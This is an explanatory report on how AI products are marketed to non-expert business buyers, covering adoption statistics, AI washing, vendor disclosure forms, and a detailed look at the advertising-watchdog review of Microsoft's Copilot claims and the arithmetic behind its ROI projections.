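# How AI products are sold to non-expert business buyers, and what evidence supports the claims

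## AI products for business: who sells them, who buys them and how they are sold

AI products for business are programs and services that companies sell to other organisations to write text, answer customers, sort documents, forecast demand or carry out office tasks with little supervision. The sellers, or vendors, include the laboratories that build the largest AI models, big software companies, consultancies, and small firms that rent another company's model and add their own interface. The buyer is often a non-expert, meaning someone who chooses or pays for the product at work but has no training in machine learning, which is the building of software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such a buyer can judge a price or a delivery date, but will find it much harder to judge whether a claim of "95% accurate" will hold on the firm's own files.

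The market is growing quickly, though estimates of AI use differ. In Britain, the share of businesses with ten or more employees using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to official figures in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026), but the average adopter had only 1.6 AI tools. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) gives figures for the European Union of 8% in 2023 and 20% in 2025, with large firms far ahead of small ones. A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), puts American use at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of workers give higher figures. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) cites research in which 43% of US workers reported using generative AI (software that produces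 text, images or code) for their jobs in early 2026. Some of those workers probably use tools their employer did not choose or pay for.

### What vendors sell

Most buyers take software off the shelf, either as a new product or as an AI feature in a program they already have, such as the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's office software. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 firms by telephone between February and May 2025. Of the firms using language AI, 71% had bought it ready-made, while 14% had developed or adapted it themselves. A small retailer explained to DSIT's interviewers, "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own." Firms were already buying ready-made AI before ChatGPT was released. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) shows that 53% of EU firms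 using AI in 2021 had bought ready-to-use products.

Other customers rent a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send text to another company's model and receive an answer, usually for a price per token (a fragment of a word). Anthropic sells access to its Claude models this way and through contracts with large customers, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell Claude through their cloud services. A shop that buys a customer-service chatbot may therefore be three sales removed from the laboratory that trained the model. The laboratory will have tested its model, but perhaps nobody in the chain has tested the chatbot on questions like those the shop's customers ask.

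No-code tools let people build a predictive model without programming. The user uploads a spreadsheet of past cases and picks the column to predict, such as whether a customer cancelled. The software fits many models to most of the rows, tests each one on rows it held back, and reports the accuracy of the best one. That number can mislead a newcomer. If 95% of customers stay, a model that predicts "stays" for everyone is 95% accurate but never identifies a customer who is about to leave.

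An AI agent takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, including operating other programs. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, distinguishes agents from AI assistants, which simplify a task but depend on human input. Its example is an agent that scans a company's network traffic and system logs, assesses a possible attack and starts the response. Many products fall between the two, such as a chatbot that can issue a refund once a clerk approves it, and vendors have a strong incentive to call these products agents.

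Finally, consultants sell advice and custom development, and they connect AI products to customers' existing systems. Only 9% of the language-AI users in DSIT's survey had outsourced development, but a firm that buys ready-made software may still need to pay someone to install it properly.

### Who decides

In a small firm, one person often decides informally. DSIT's interviewers found that micro and small businesses commonly worked by trial and error, and one respondent called the process "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". Of the 104 surveyed firms that planned to adopt AI within a year, 47% had set no specific budget. Larger firms more often asked for a financial case. In these firms, a department head or technical manager typically proposes the product, and an owner or executive approves the spending. A manager at a medium-sized construction company told DSIT he would expect to follow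 this process.

Big organisations buy by committee. Forrester, a research firm that advises both vendors and buyers, reports in *The State Of Business Buying* on a 2025 survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers worldwide. The average decision involved 13 people inside the organisation and nine outside it. Buying groups had 14 members when the product included generative AI and seven when it did not. Procurement staff, who run purchases and negotiate terms, were among the decision-makers in 53% of buying cycles. Public bodies averaged 14 internal participants, according to Forrester's *New Report Released On The State Of Buying In The Public Sector*.

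These figures describe very different buyers from those in DSIT's sample, which includes firms with five employees. A larger group doesn't necessarily know more about AI, since it may include lawyers, accountants and security staff but nobody who can test a model. In DSIT's 100 follow-up interviews, very few businesses could explain how agentic AI works, and even firms already using AI were often unclear about the underlying technology.

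### From advertisement to renewal

Business purchases increasingly begin with a question to a chatbot rather than an advertisement, a trade fair or a call from a salesperson. In Forrester's *B2B Buyers Make Zero-Click Number One*, 94% of business buyers reported using AI during a purchase. They named AI search as their most meaningful source of information twice as often as any other source, including vendors' websites and sales staff. The answers may still repeat vendors' claims, since AI search tools may draw on the same marketing pages.

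The vendor then demonstrates the product, usually choosing the task and the data. Bhattacharya, writing for the consultancy Korn Ferry, quotes an adviser who recommends asking to try the tool because a demonstration of AI costs so little. This advice is sound but incomplete because, as Sandle (2026) argues in *The questions every buyer needs to ask an AI vendor*, the product's value depends on how reliably it works in everyday use with imperfect data.

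A pilot, meaning a limited trial inside the buying organisation before a full purchase, comes closer to showing how a product performs in ordinary use. Forrester (2026) reports that more than 60% of business buyers use some form of trial, rising to 78% among those spending $10 million or more. Just over a third of buyers planned to move to a full paid version with the same provider. This does not necessarily mean that the other trials failed, because a buyer who tries three rival products and picks the best also converts only one trial in three. Forrester advises vendors to build trial experiences that prove long-term value. This is a sensible way to sell, but such a trial is a poor substitute for a test the buyer designs.

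The parties then sign a contract that sets the price (per user, per token or per completed task), the term, and sometimes a promised level of service. The buyer's staff connect the product to their systems and learn to use it. The contract comes up for renewal one or more years later, when changing supplier has become awkward. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) complains that introductory prices look generous for three years and renewal costs then come as a surprise, and that vendors leave training and the redesign of work to the customer. This is an opinion piece by someone with a background in enterprise technology, and it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

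### Washing, substantiation and return on investment

AI washing means overstating how much AI a product contains or what that AI can do. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental merits. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts it into types. A vendor may relabel a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered", advertise a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work, add a basic model that doesn't change the result, or keep quiet about known failures. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common each type is.

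Agent washing, the newer variety, means relabelling chatbots, assistants or ordinary automation as AI agents. Gartner (2025) used the term in June 2025 for products rebranded "without substantial agentic capabilities", though what counts as "substantial" is a matter of judgement.

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser has for a claim when it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reaffirmed in a 1984 policy statement that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before an advertisement runs. A company that says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it. The evidence required for a reasonable basis depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect.

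Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from a purchase minus its cost, divided by its cost. A manager at a hotel or catering business told DSIT's interviewers that the owner would probably approve a £50,000 product that saved £100,000 over two years. The ROI would be (100,000 − 50,000) / 50,000, or 100%. If the firm also spends £30,000 on tidying its data, training staff and checking the output, the total cost of ownership (everything a buyer pays over the product's life) rises to £80,000 and the ROI falls to 25%. If the savings then come to only £70,000, the firm loses £10,000. Saving an hour of staff time is a financial gain only if the firm pays for fewer hours or gets something worth having from the freed hour.

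### Four things people call hype

Buyers and journalists use "hype" for at least four kinds of statement, and each needs different evidence. Suppose a vendor advertises its invoice-reading product as 99% accurate.

The statement is false if the product gets 91% right under the conditions the advertisement describes. Anyone with a fair sample of invoices can show this at any time.

If a vendor never measured accuracy, its accuracy claim is unsupported, though it may still be true. Under the FTC's policy, a company that lacked a reasonable basis for a claim when it advertised has broken the law even if later tests support the claim, although the agency says bringing a case would then often be inappropriate. Outsiders have trouble proving that a claim is unsupported because the vendor may have good unpublished tests.

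A true statement can also mislead by omission. The product may have read 99% of invoices correctly in the vendor's test, but the test used only clean, typed ones and the customer's suppliers send photographs of crumpled paper. Or the figure may include corrections by the vendor's own staff. According to the MLM Law Library, a legal reference site, the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deceptive practices treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decision to buy.

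"This will halve your accounting costs by 2028" is a forecast, so nobody can check it on the day of the sale. A buyer can examine the reasoning behind it, the forecaster's record, and any claim it implies about the present, such as that existing customers are already on course to halve their costs.

Forecasts deserve more suspicion than they tend to get, including those from firms that sell no AI product. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August it predicted that 40% would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, but wrote "up to 40%" further down the same press release. The two categories may differ, but a non-expert would struggle to say how. News coverage can also make a prediction sound more certain. Gartner forecast that more than 40% of agentic AI projects would be cancelled by the end of 2027, and ITPro's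 *‘Agent washing’ is here* presented the reasons for those future cancellations as something a recent study had "found".

### Sales promises since the 1980s

Vendors have sold AI to business for over forty years. In the 1980s they sold expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules, promising that any employee could draw on the best expert's judgement. Some worked, such as XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete customers' computer orders and credited with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. But somebody had to keep thousands of rules up to date, and many other projects never produced enough benefit to justify that work. The market for the specialised computers that ran such programs collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance.

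IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM went on to sell products under the Watson name to hospitals, banks and call centres. Its most ambitious promise was that Watson would read medical research and advise doctors on treatment. The quiz win was a real achievement, but it was little evidence that Watson could handle patients' records. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system for advising on cancer treatment, according to university auditors, and shelved it before it entered routine care. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

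No-code machine learning spread in the later 2010s. Google launched its Cloud AutoML service in 2018 for businesses with limited expertise, and Amazon and others sold similar tools. The software chose and fitted models automatically, but users still had to gather suitable examples and notice when new data no longer resembled them. In the same years, the "AI" label became valuable to companies. Bhattacharya cites a 2019 study of European start-ups in which four in ten supposed AI companies had hardly any AI, and describes an appliance maker whose "smart" fridge required users to type in its contents.

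After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, vendors changed their pitch again. They offered software that anyone could instruct in plain language, and promised faster writing, research and customer service. Adoption rose steeply. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 75% of businesses using AI estimated that it had improved workforce productivity, but 77% had seen no change in revenue. From 2024 vendors promoted agents that they said would complete whole tasks. By June 2025 Gartner was warning that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. That October, in a survey by Gartner (2025), 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were piloting or using agents said vendors' agents fell short of the business performance promised. Half of all the leaders surveyed said their own organisations lacked the technical readiness for agents, which may explain part of the shortfall.

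Those complaints concern the products of 2025, and the technology has improved a great deal since. In June 2025 a Gartner analyst wrote that current models lacked the maturity to pursue complex business goals on their own. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A buyer can still get poor results, for example because the vendor built the product on a cheaper model or because the buyer's records are disorganized. A vendor with no evidence may also be selling something that works. If nobody has tested the claim that a product saves 40% of a clerk's time, the true figure could be 5% or 60%.

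## What vendors claim in advertising and disclosure documents

Vendors of business AI tend to make the same few promises: that a product is AI, works without people, is accurate and fast, saves money, can be used by anyone, fits into the customer's existing systems, and is safe or complies with the law. Each promise needs its own measurement, and a vendor that has measured accuracy carefully may not know whether its product saves money.

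Most of the examples below come from forms that vendors had filled in for US local governments by October 2025. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 of these forms and quotes from them without naming the vendors. The forms are meant to tell buyers how a product works, but vendors know that prospective customers will read them, and many of the answers read like advertising.

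### What would make each claim true

Whether a product counts as AI depends on the definition. In their interviews, Kuehnert and colleagues included any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet formula that ranks customers by how late they pay would qualify. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a review of 264 AI vendors, includes only companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. To test a vendor's claim that a product is AI, someone would have to find out which part of the advertised result comes from a trained model, for example by comparing the product's output with that of a few simple rules. Often the buyer has no reason to care, because a product that sorts invoices correctly using fixed rules is still worth having, even if the AI label overstates the technology.

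One vendor promised "always-available, tireless, and patient support". Availability is easy to measure, since the vendor can log the hours when the service was running. It is harder to measure how well the product works without people. This depends on the share of all enquiries it settles with nobody stepping in, and the count should account for customers who gave up and telephoned, as well as any work the vendor's own employees do behind the scenes. Another vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". This may be a good safeguard, but the buyer should find out who pays for the reviewers.

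A third form reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The figure means little without the test questions, how many there were, and the rule for marking an answer right. If the product got 18 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If it got 1,800 out of 2,000 right, the margin of error is a little over one percentage point, at least for questions like those in the test. Some advertised figures are far higher, such as the 99.98% that Pangram gave for its detector of AI-written text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

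Claims about speed need a comparison. One vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". To know this, the vendor would have to time similar people writing similar reports with and without the product, and include the time they spend checking the software's drafts. Suppose a report normally takes an hour and the software cuts the writing to 12 minutes, a reduction of 80%. If the author then spends 20 minutes looking for mistakes, the whole job takes 32 minutes, a reduction of 47%. Both figures are correct, but the buyer needs the second one to judge how much working time the product frees.

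A promise to "help municipalities maximize efficiency" is too vague to test. A testable claim about savings would include customers' total spending on a task before and after the purchase, with the product's running costs counted, and a comparison with spending at similar organisations that did not buy it. Users' opinions are easier to collect, and Microsoft's Copilot advertising has cited the share of users who said they were more productive.

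"No code" is usually true in the literal sense that the user writes no program. "No training needed" is a claim about what people can do, and it could be tested by giving 30 ordinary office workers the product and a real task, without help, and counting how many get it right. Counting how many finish isn't enough, because someone can find the software easy to use and still build and trust a useless model, like the customer-cancellation one described earlier.

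"Easy integration" can mean that the product has an API, or that it exchanges data reliably with a ten-year-old accounting system. To test the claim, a buyer can ask how much time and money customers spent between signing the contract and using the product routinely, both typically and in the worst case. The figures should include customers who abandoned the product. A vendor with existing customers should be able to provide them.

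Safety claims cover several things at once. One form offered "thoughtful design [that] ensures you can use AI safely, responsibly, and ethically". To support this, a vendor would need to know how often the product gives harmful or wrong answers, whether it does worse for some groups of people, and what happens when someone tries to trick it. Compliance also depends on how the customer uses the product, because software that is lawful for drafting emails may not be lawful for ranking job applicants. Agencies told Kuehnert and colleagues that they often rely on certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO standards. These cover an organisation's security and management practices, not how its model behaves. It is easier to check whether outsiders can report a flaw, and some of the vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* had no public channel for such reports.

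Some vendor claims are too vague to test, such as the claim that a product will "revolutionize government operations", and a buyer loses nothing by skipping them.

### The GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition is a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 to share tools for overseeing AI, and more than 600 public bodies have joined. Its FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions on topics including the system's purpose, training data and performance, which vendors answer in their own words. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms, and in practice vendors must submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

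Kuehnert and colleagues assessed whether the answers would help a government judge a product. Two researchers separately scored each form on a three-point scale written by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant general information that supported some inferences, and 3 meant specifics. The researchers judged the forms as experts because buyers may lack the knowledge to do so, and a purchasing officer is unlikely to understand a technical claim that an expert can't interpret. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

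Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score for intended use and its limits. They did much worse on training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score, ten got 2 and seven got 3. A typical low-scoring answer referred to data "collected with proprietary methods". A vendor of permit-checking software got 2 because it said it used historical project files from municipal permitting departments but didn't name the municipalities. A vendor of writing software gave one of the top answers, explaining that it trains on a random sample of text from free individual accounts after removing identifying details.

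Twenty-one forms gave no performance results. Eighteen of these named a measure, such as the error rate in transcribing speech, but gave no figure. The other forms gave figures but left out much of what a reader would need to interpret them, and none got the top score. No vendor reported results on a publicly available data set, so outsiders couldn't repeat a test or compare two products on the same data. The vendor of an office chatbot gave one of the more candid answers, stating its current precision as 79.5% and its target as 90%. That answer scored 2 because it didn't explain how the vendor had tested, and to a careless reader it would look worse than a competitor's claim of "high accuracy" with no figure.

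This kind of study, known as content analysis, can show what documents contain and omit, but not whether the contents are true. Kuehnert and colleagues did not run any of the products, so the chatbot's 79.5% could be wrong. A vendor that never tested its product also gets the same score as one that tested it thoroughly and kept the results private. The scores involve judgement too, because the scale was not written for this form and the researchers had to decide which questions matched which criteria. All the vendors had chosen to take part in an initiative to promote openness. Vendors that did not take part may disclose even less, but the study has no data on them.

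### Why vendors say so little

The interviews suggest that many vendors had practical reasons for being vague. Under US public records laws, a competitor can request documents a company sends to a government. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared revealing the instructions they write for a model or how they adapt it to a task. For a small firm that rents its model from a large laboratory, these may be most of what it owns. Publishing a number also carries legal risk, because a customer can hold a vendor to "90%" far more easily than to "high accuracy".

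Some vendors didn't have the information. A company that builds on a model such as GPT-4 can't describe the model's training data if the laboratory won't disclose it. That justifies leaving the training data question blank, but not leaving out performance, because a vendor can test its finished product without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

Vendors also had little incentive to give detailed answers. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate or technically sound. Several vendors saw the registry as a way to get noticed, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Some buyers weren't asking for technical detail either. A finance specialist in a small city said in an interview that how the AI was programmed didn't matter, only how it solved the problem. That is a sensible priority, but buyers also need evidence to judge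 whether a product solves the problem, and the forms contained little.

Some vendors did benefit from openness. One said that sharing more had brought it better opportunities with state and local governments. A privacy specialist at a city agency described a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should treat the disclosure form as the start of a conversation and get their evidence from independent audits, trials and tests. This seems right, although a small business considering a single purchase has less power than a city to make a vendor keep talking.

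### Start-ups and their rivals

For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young US companies in fields such as healthcare, fitness and business analytics. Many regarded "AI" as a marketing term with no precise technical meaning. They were annoyed by rivals who used the label without doing anything they considered real AI, but admitted to using the same tactics. They believed the label gave them credibility with investors and clients, but few could give a concrete example of how it had helped.

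The interviews also show how an accuracy figure can mislead without being made up. One entrepreneur said that outsiders expected to see 90% or more, whatever the measure: "People just have artificial concepts of what's good and what's bad." If a product fell short on "top 3" accuracy, which counts a result as correct when the right answer is among the software's three best guesses, the company could switch to "top 5" and report a higher score without changing the product.

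One company trained and tested its model on varied data so that it would cope with real customers. Competitors used more uniform data and got higher scores, so the company looked worse in head-to-head comparisons. A buyer who chooses the product with the highest advertised score may therefore be choosing the one with the easiest test. Investors weren't always impressed by scientific care either, and one dismissed a presentation about it as a "science project". But another company found that listing scientific references on its website attracted the early customers it wanted.

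These accounts come from 23 people who agreed to talk, and they predate ChatGPT. Investors may have become harder to impress since then, as Dimitri Masin, who runs the AI start-up Gradient Labs, argues in The Next Web's *VCs are growing wary of ‘AI-washing’* (2025). His opinion carries some weight, but he benefits if readers count his company among the genuine ones. The incentive that Winecoff and Watkins describe doesn't depend on any particular technology, and it will last as long as buyers compare percentages without comparing the tests that produced them.

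### Failures before ChatGPT

Exaggerated advertising is only one reason a product may disappoint. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) identified 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, in a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the causes into four groups: attempts to do the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a person's face; engineering faults; breakdowns after release, when products met unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attacks; and vendors overstating or misrepresenting what their products could do.

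Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people accused filed for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. New York's transport authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme despite a reported error rate of 100% in a trial.

Raji and colleagues argue that critics and regulators often share the vendor's assumption that a product works. Their example is software for screening job applicants. Audits of such software typically check that it selects people from different groups at similar rates, but rarely check whether those people turn out to be good at the job, so software that chose at random would tend to pass. A buyer who receives a long document about fairness and responsible design still needs to ask for evidence that the product works.

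The paper opens by stating that AI systems in use "often do not work", but its evidence can't show how often, because it collects reported failures and nobody knows how many other products worked. The cases also come from a period when the technology was far weaker than it is now. They are more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast of how a product bought in 2026 will perform.

### Scoring what companies tell investors

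Several recent studies try to measure AI washing on a large scale by comparing what companies say with what they do. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, calls these "AI talk" and "AI walk". To measure talk, Li counted AI-related words in the prepared remarks that executives of US public companies made to investors between 2016 and 2024, gave more weight to the words most closely associated with "AI" in that year, and divided by the length of the remarks. Li used a language model to exclude passages about AI that the company outsourced. The walk score is roughly the percentage of jobs described in employees' online résumés that involve AI, so a company with 12 such jobs out of 1,000 would score about 1.2.

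Talk about AI did not predict later hiring, even over two years. Li's later poster on *AI Washing* reports that companies that talk more about AI also tend to expand their AI workforce more, probably because large, rich companies do more of both. But when a company starts to talk about AI more than it used to, extra hiring doesn't follow. The poster counts 246 episodes up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about AI and then hired no AI staff for two years. Some of these companies may have exaggerated, but others may have dropped their plans or given the work to existing staff whose résumés don't mention AI.

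Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, applied a similar method to about 2,300 listed companies in China. They counted AI terms in reports and used an image-reading model to judge whether the accompanying slides contained technical detail or just decoration. They compared this with an investment score based on patents, spending on software and data, and the pay of technical staff. They classified 12.4% of company-quarters as AI washing, meaning that a company's talk about AI was in the top 30% for its industry while its investment over the next year was in the bottom half.

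That figure depends mostly on the cutoffs the researchers chose, and it is not the share of companies that deceive people. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 15% of cases (30% × 50%) would meet both conditions by chance, which is slightly more than the actual result. The investment score is also only a loose measure of AI investment, because it counts the pay of all technical research staff, including those who work on batteries or drugs.

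*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) covers reports to the US financial regulator by companies that were in the S&P 500 index of large firms at some point between 2017 and 2025. A language model sorted 26,279 passages about AI, and the totals were then corrected using a human check of 1,000 of them. The correction was important because the model had missed almost half of the passages that reported actual use. A passage counted as actual use only if it stated that the company was already using a particular AI technology for a particular purpose.

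Passages reporting actual use of AI rose from about 8 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to about 25 in 2023–2025. All passages about AI rose much faster, from 29 to 185 per 100 filings, so the share reporting actual use fell from 26% to 13%. Most of the growth was general or unclear discussion rather than plans or trials. Much of that discussion may be sincere, because companies also have to warn investors about risks, including those from AI. The study shows that how often a company mentions AI is a poor guide to how much AI it uses. Karasan doesn't check whether the systems exist or bring any benefit.

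All this is weak evidence about sales pitches. Li's study and Wen and Guo's both exclude technology companies, so most of the firms they cover use AI rather than sell it. Executives addressing investors also have different motives from salespeople. In Li's data, more talk of AI was associated with a small rise in the share price in the days around the announcement, which an executive might want regardless of product sales.

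The same company may also use different language for different readers. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, suggest that companies write cautiously in annual reports and make bolder claims in promotional images and videos. Their system compares claims across all three, and against patents and job advertisements. The idea is plausible because an annual report has legal consequences and lawyers read it before publication, but Wen and Guo give it as a reason for building the system and have not measured it. Many of the vendors that sell to a shop or a town council are private companies with no shareholders' calls or stock-market filings to analyse. Their claims appear on websites, in demonstrations and in forms like the FactSheet, which far fewer researchers have studied.

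## The evidence vendors offer for their claims

Buyers who ask for proof usually get a demonstration, a test score, a survey of users, a story about another customer or a study that estimates the return on the purchase. They seldom learn how the vendor produced this evidence. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid add-on to Microsoft's office programs, is an exception. In 2025 an American advertising watchdog asked Microsoft for the evidence behind its website claims and published the findings.

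### The Copilot decision

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division in 1971 to police itself. The Division asks advertisers for their evidence and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone, but it can refer companies that don't cooperate to the FTC. It opened the Copilot inquiry on its own initiative and closed it on 30 May 2025.

The National Advertising Division's *Case No. 7390* (2025) covers Microsoft's claims about Copilot. Microsoft wrote that Copilot could "synthesize and summarize large amounts of data", draft new text from a user's files, and work "seamlessly across all your data". It also claimed that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster, that Copilot saved 420 hours a day, and that 71% of users said it saved them time on mundane tasks. Microsoft cited a projected ROI of 112% to 457% over three years. It also claimed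 that 67% of users said they were more productive over 6 weeks, 70% over 10 weeks, and 75% over more than 10 weeks.

Microsoft submitted product demonstrations, references to its support pages and press releases, internal records of complaints and errors, and studies of productivity and ROI. The demonstrations showed Copilot summarising and comparing long documents, drafting emails, rewriting text and outlining a presentation. The Division accepted the claims that Copilot could do these things.

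The Division also thought readers would assume that Copilot had no important limits on the size or type of file. Microsoft's support pages gave limits of 80,000 words for summarising and 3,000 for rewriting, but the advertising claims didn't link to those pages. Microsoft defended itself with usage records, which showed that few customers had complained about the limits and that, in a typical working week, very few requests had failed or come back cut short because a file was too big. The Division concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product, though the records can't show how many users had learned not to try long files. Any vendor of online software can count how often its product fails in ordinary use, but buyers rarely think to ask for this kind of evidence.

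Microsoft had less success defending the word "seamlessly". Copilot could create a document in Word and slides in PowerPoint, but Business Chat, a chatbot also called Copilot, could only produce text. Users had to copy its answers into the other programs by hand. The Division decided that buyers wouldn't necessarily understand the difference and recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the chatbot's limits.

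The Division also rejected the claim that 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive. Microsoft's evidence was a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The Division objected that the survey measured how productive people felt, and that people who know a product is supposed to make them more productive may say that it does. Microsoft argued that users must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool. It had also written that users "say" they are more productive, which was literally true. The Division replied that exact percentages tied to exact numbers of weeks look like measured results even with the word "say", and told Microsoft to drop the claim or disclose its basis. This is the most debatable part of the decision, but a busy manager could easily misremember the claim as "75% more productive".

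The Division never judged the other five numbers, so the case does not show that claims such as "29% faster" were false. During the inquiry, Microsoft reported that it had removed the five numbers from its website "in the ordinary course of business" and would not use them again. The Division treats withdrawn claims as if it had recommended their withdrawal, but only so that it can act if they reappear.

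Microsoft had argued that its audience was IT and business decision-makers, most of whom already had a relationship with the company and could question an account manager during a sales process that typically lasted about nine months. But the claims were on a public website, and the Division found that their audience included "non-technical business consumers" as well as IT professionals. Citing a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, it held that a later explanation cannot make up for a misleading claim that drew the customer into the sales process. This makes practical sense because a firm with ten employees may never have an account manager, and a buyer who has one may already have dropped rival products and argued for the budget before hearing about a limitation.

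In its reply, Microsoft welcomed the Division's recognition of its "robust and objective evidence" about what Copilot could do. It disagreed with the Division's conclusions about its phrasing and what its advertising implied, but said it would follow the recommendations.

### Where the numbers came from

The withdrawn figures came from an experiment that Microsoft described in a report on Copilot's earliest users. It involved 147 people hired through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Everyone searched for information, summarised a recorded meeting and wrote a blog post, but only one group had Copilot. That group took 29 minutes and 42 seconds on average, against 42 minutes and 6 seconds for the others, and there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy. This is reasonable evidence that the Copilot of 2023 saved time on those three tasks, but "everyday tasks" covers far more,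 including work that Copilot may not have helped with at all.

The first draft of the blog post took 8 minutes and 12 seconds with Copilot and 13 minutes and 48 seconds without it, a saving of 41%. The advertised figure of 43% probably came from Microsoft's chart, which rounded the times to 8 and 14 minutes. A buyer could have found this small error by recalculating the percentage.

In another test, 60 Microsoft employees summarised a 35-minute meeting they had missed. Those with Copilot finished nearly four times faster than those who reviewed the recording and transcript, saving half an hour. Their summaries contained 11 of the 15 important details, against 12 for the other group. Using Copilot might not have been faster than a five-minute call to someone who was at the meeting.

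Gains in real work may be smaller. Microsoft also compared 6,500 of its customer service staff who used a version of Copilot with 5,000 who did not, and reported a 12% cut in the time to resolve a case. It has since published a much stronger study, a randomised experiment on office workers, which a later section covers.

The 71% came from a survey of 297 people at companies in Copilot's early access programme in October and November 2023. Companies that join such a programme are probably keener on the product than most companies. Microsoft left out anyone who had used Copilot for less than three weeks, and it asked about particular programs only if respondents used Copilot in them at least weekly. So when 85% said Copilot helped them reach a good first draft faster, the figure excluded people who had tried it in Word and gone back to writing without it.

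The claim about weeks of use has a similar problem. "Over the course of" suggests that Microsoft followed the same people, but the survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time. Suppose 100 people start using Copilot and 67 find it makes them more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop using it by the tenth week, 67 of the remaining 89, or 75%, find it makes them more productive, although nobody has changed their mind. The published percentages can't show whether this happened. *The 11-by-11 Tipping Point*, the Microsoft page that carried the claim, identifies the source in a note as a "consumer perception survey", which is the kind of disclosure the Division wanted.

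Surveys can still be useful to a buyer, since a tool that staff dislike is unlikely to save them time. Microsoft's users reported saving an average of 14 minutes a day. Microsoft calculated this cautiously, using the lowest value in each range users chose, so "5–10 minutes" counted as five. But a total such as "420 hours a day" should be reported with the number of people it covers. At 14 minutes each, saving that much would take 1,800 people.

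### The arithmetic of an ROI study

The projected ROI of 112% to 457% matches a study that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester (2024). Forrester interviewed eight people whose organisations were trying Copilot without paying for licences, and surveyed 351 decision-makers who were only considering such products. It used their answers to invent a composite company with 25,000 employees and $6.25 billion in annual revenue. For this company, it estimated three-year costs of $17.0 million and benefits of $36.0 million in the low scenario and $94.4 million in the high one, which gives the two advertised percentages. Microsoft correctly called them projections, since no real company had earned either return.

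A year later Forrester (2025) repeated the exercise with 16 decision-makers at 12 organisations, whose names Microsoft supplied, and 367 survey respondents, all of whom had used the product. The composite had the same revenue and workforce and gave out licences at the same pace, to 3,000 employees in the first year, 6,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. Its ROI was 116%, near the bottom of the earlier range.

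The largest benefit was saved time. In the first year 2,010 of the users worked outside sales, marketing and customer service, whose gains Forrester counted separately. It assumed that each of the 2,010 saved nine hours a month, that an hour of their time cost $38, and that half the saved time turned into useful work:

2,010 × 9 hours × 12 months × $38 × 50% = $4,124,520

Forrester then took off 10% for the risk that the estimate was too high. It did the same calculation for the other two years and reduced later amounts by 10% a year, because money received later is worth less. The three years came to $18.8 million. Extra sales added $14.8 million, and faster training of new staff and lower turnover added $3.2 million, for a total of $36.8 million. Costs were $17.1 million, so the ROI was (36.8 − 17.1) / 17.1, or about 116%.

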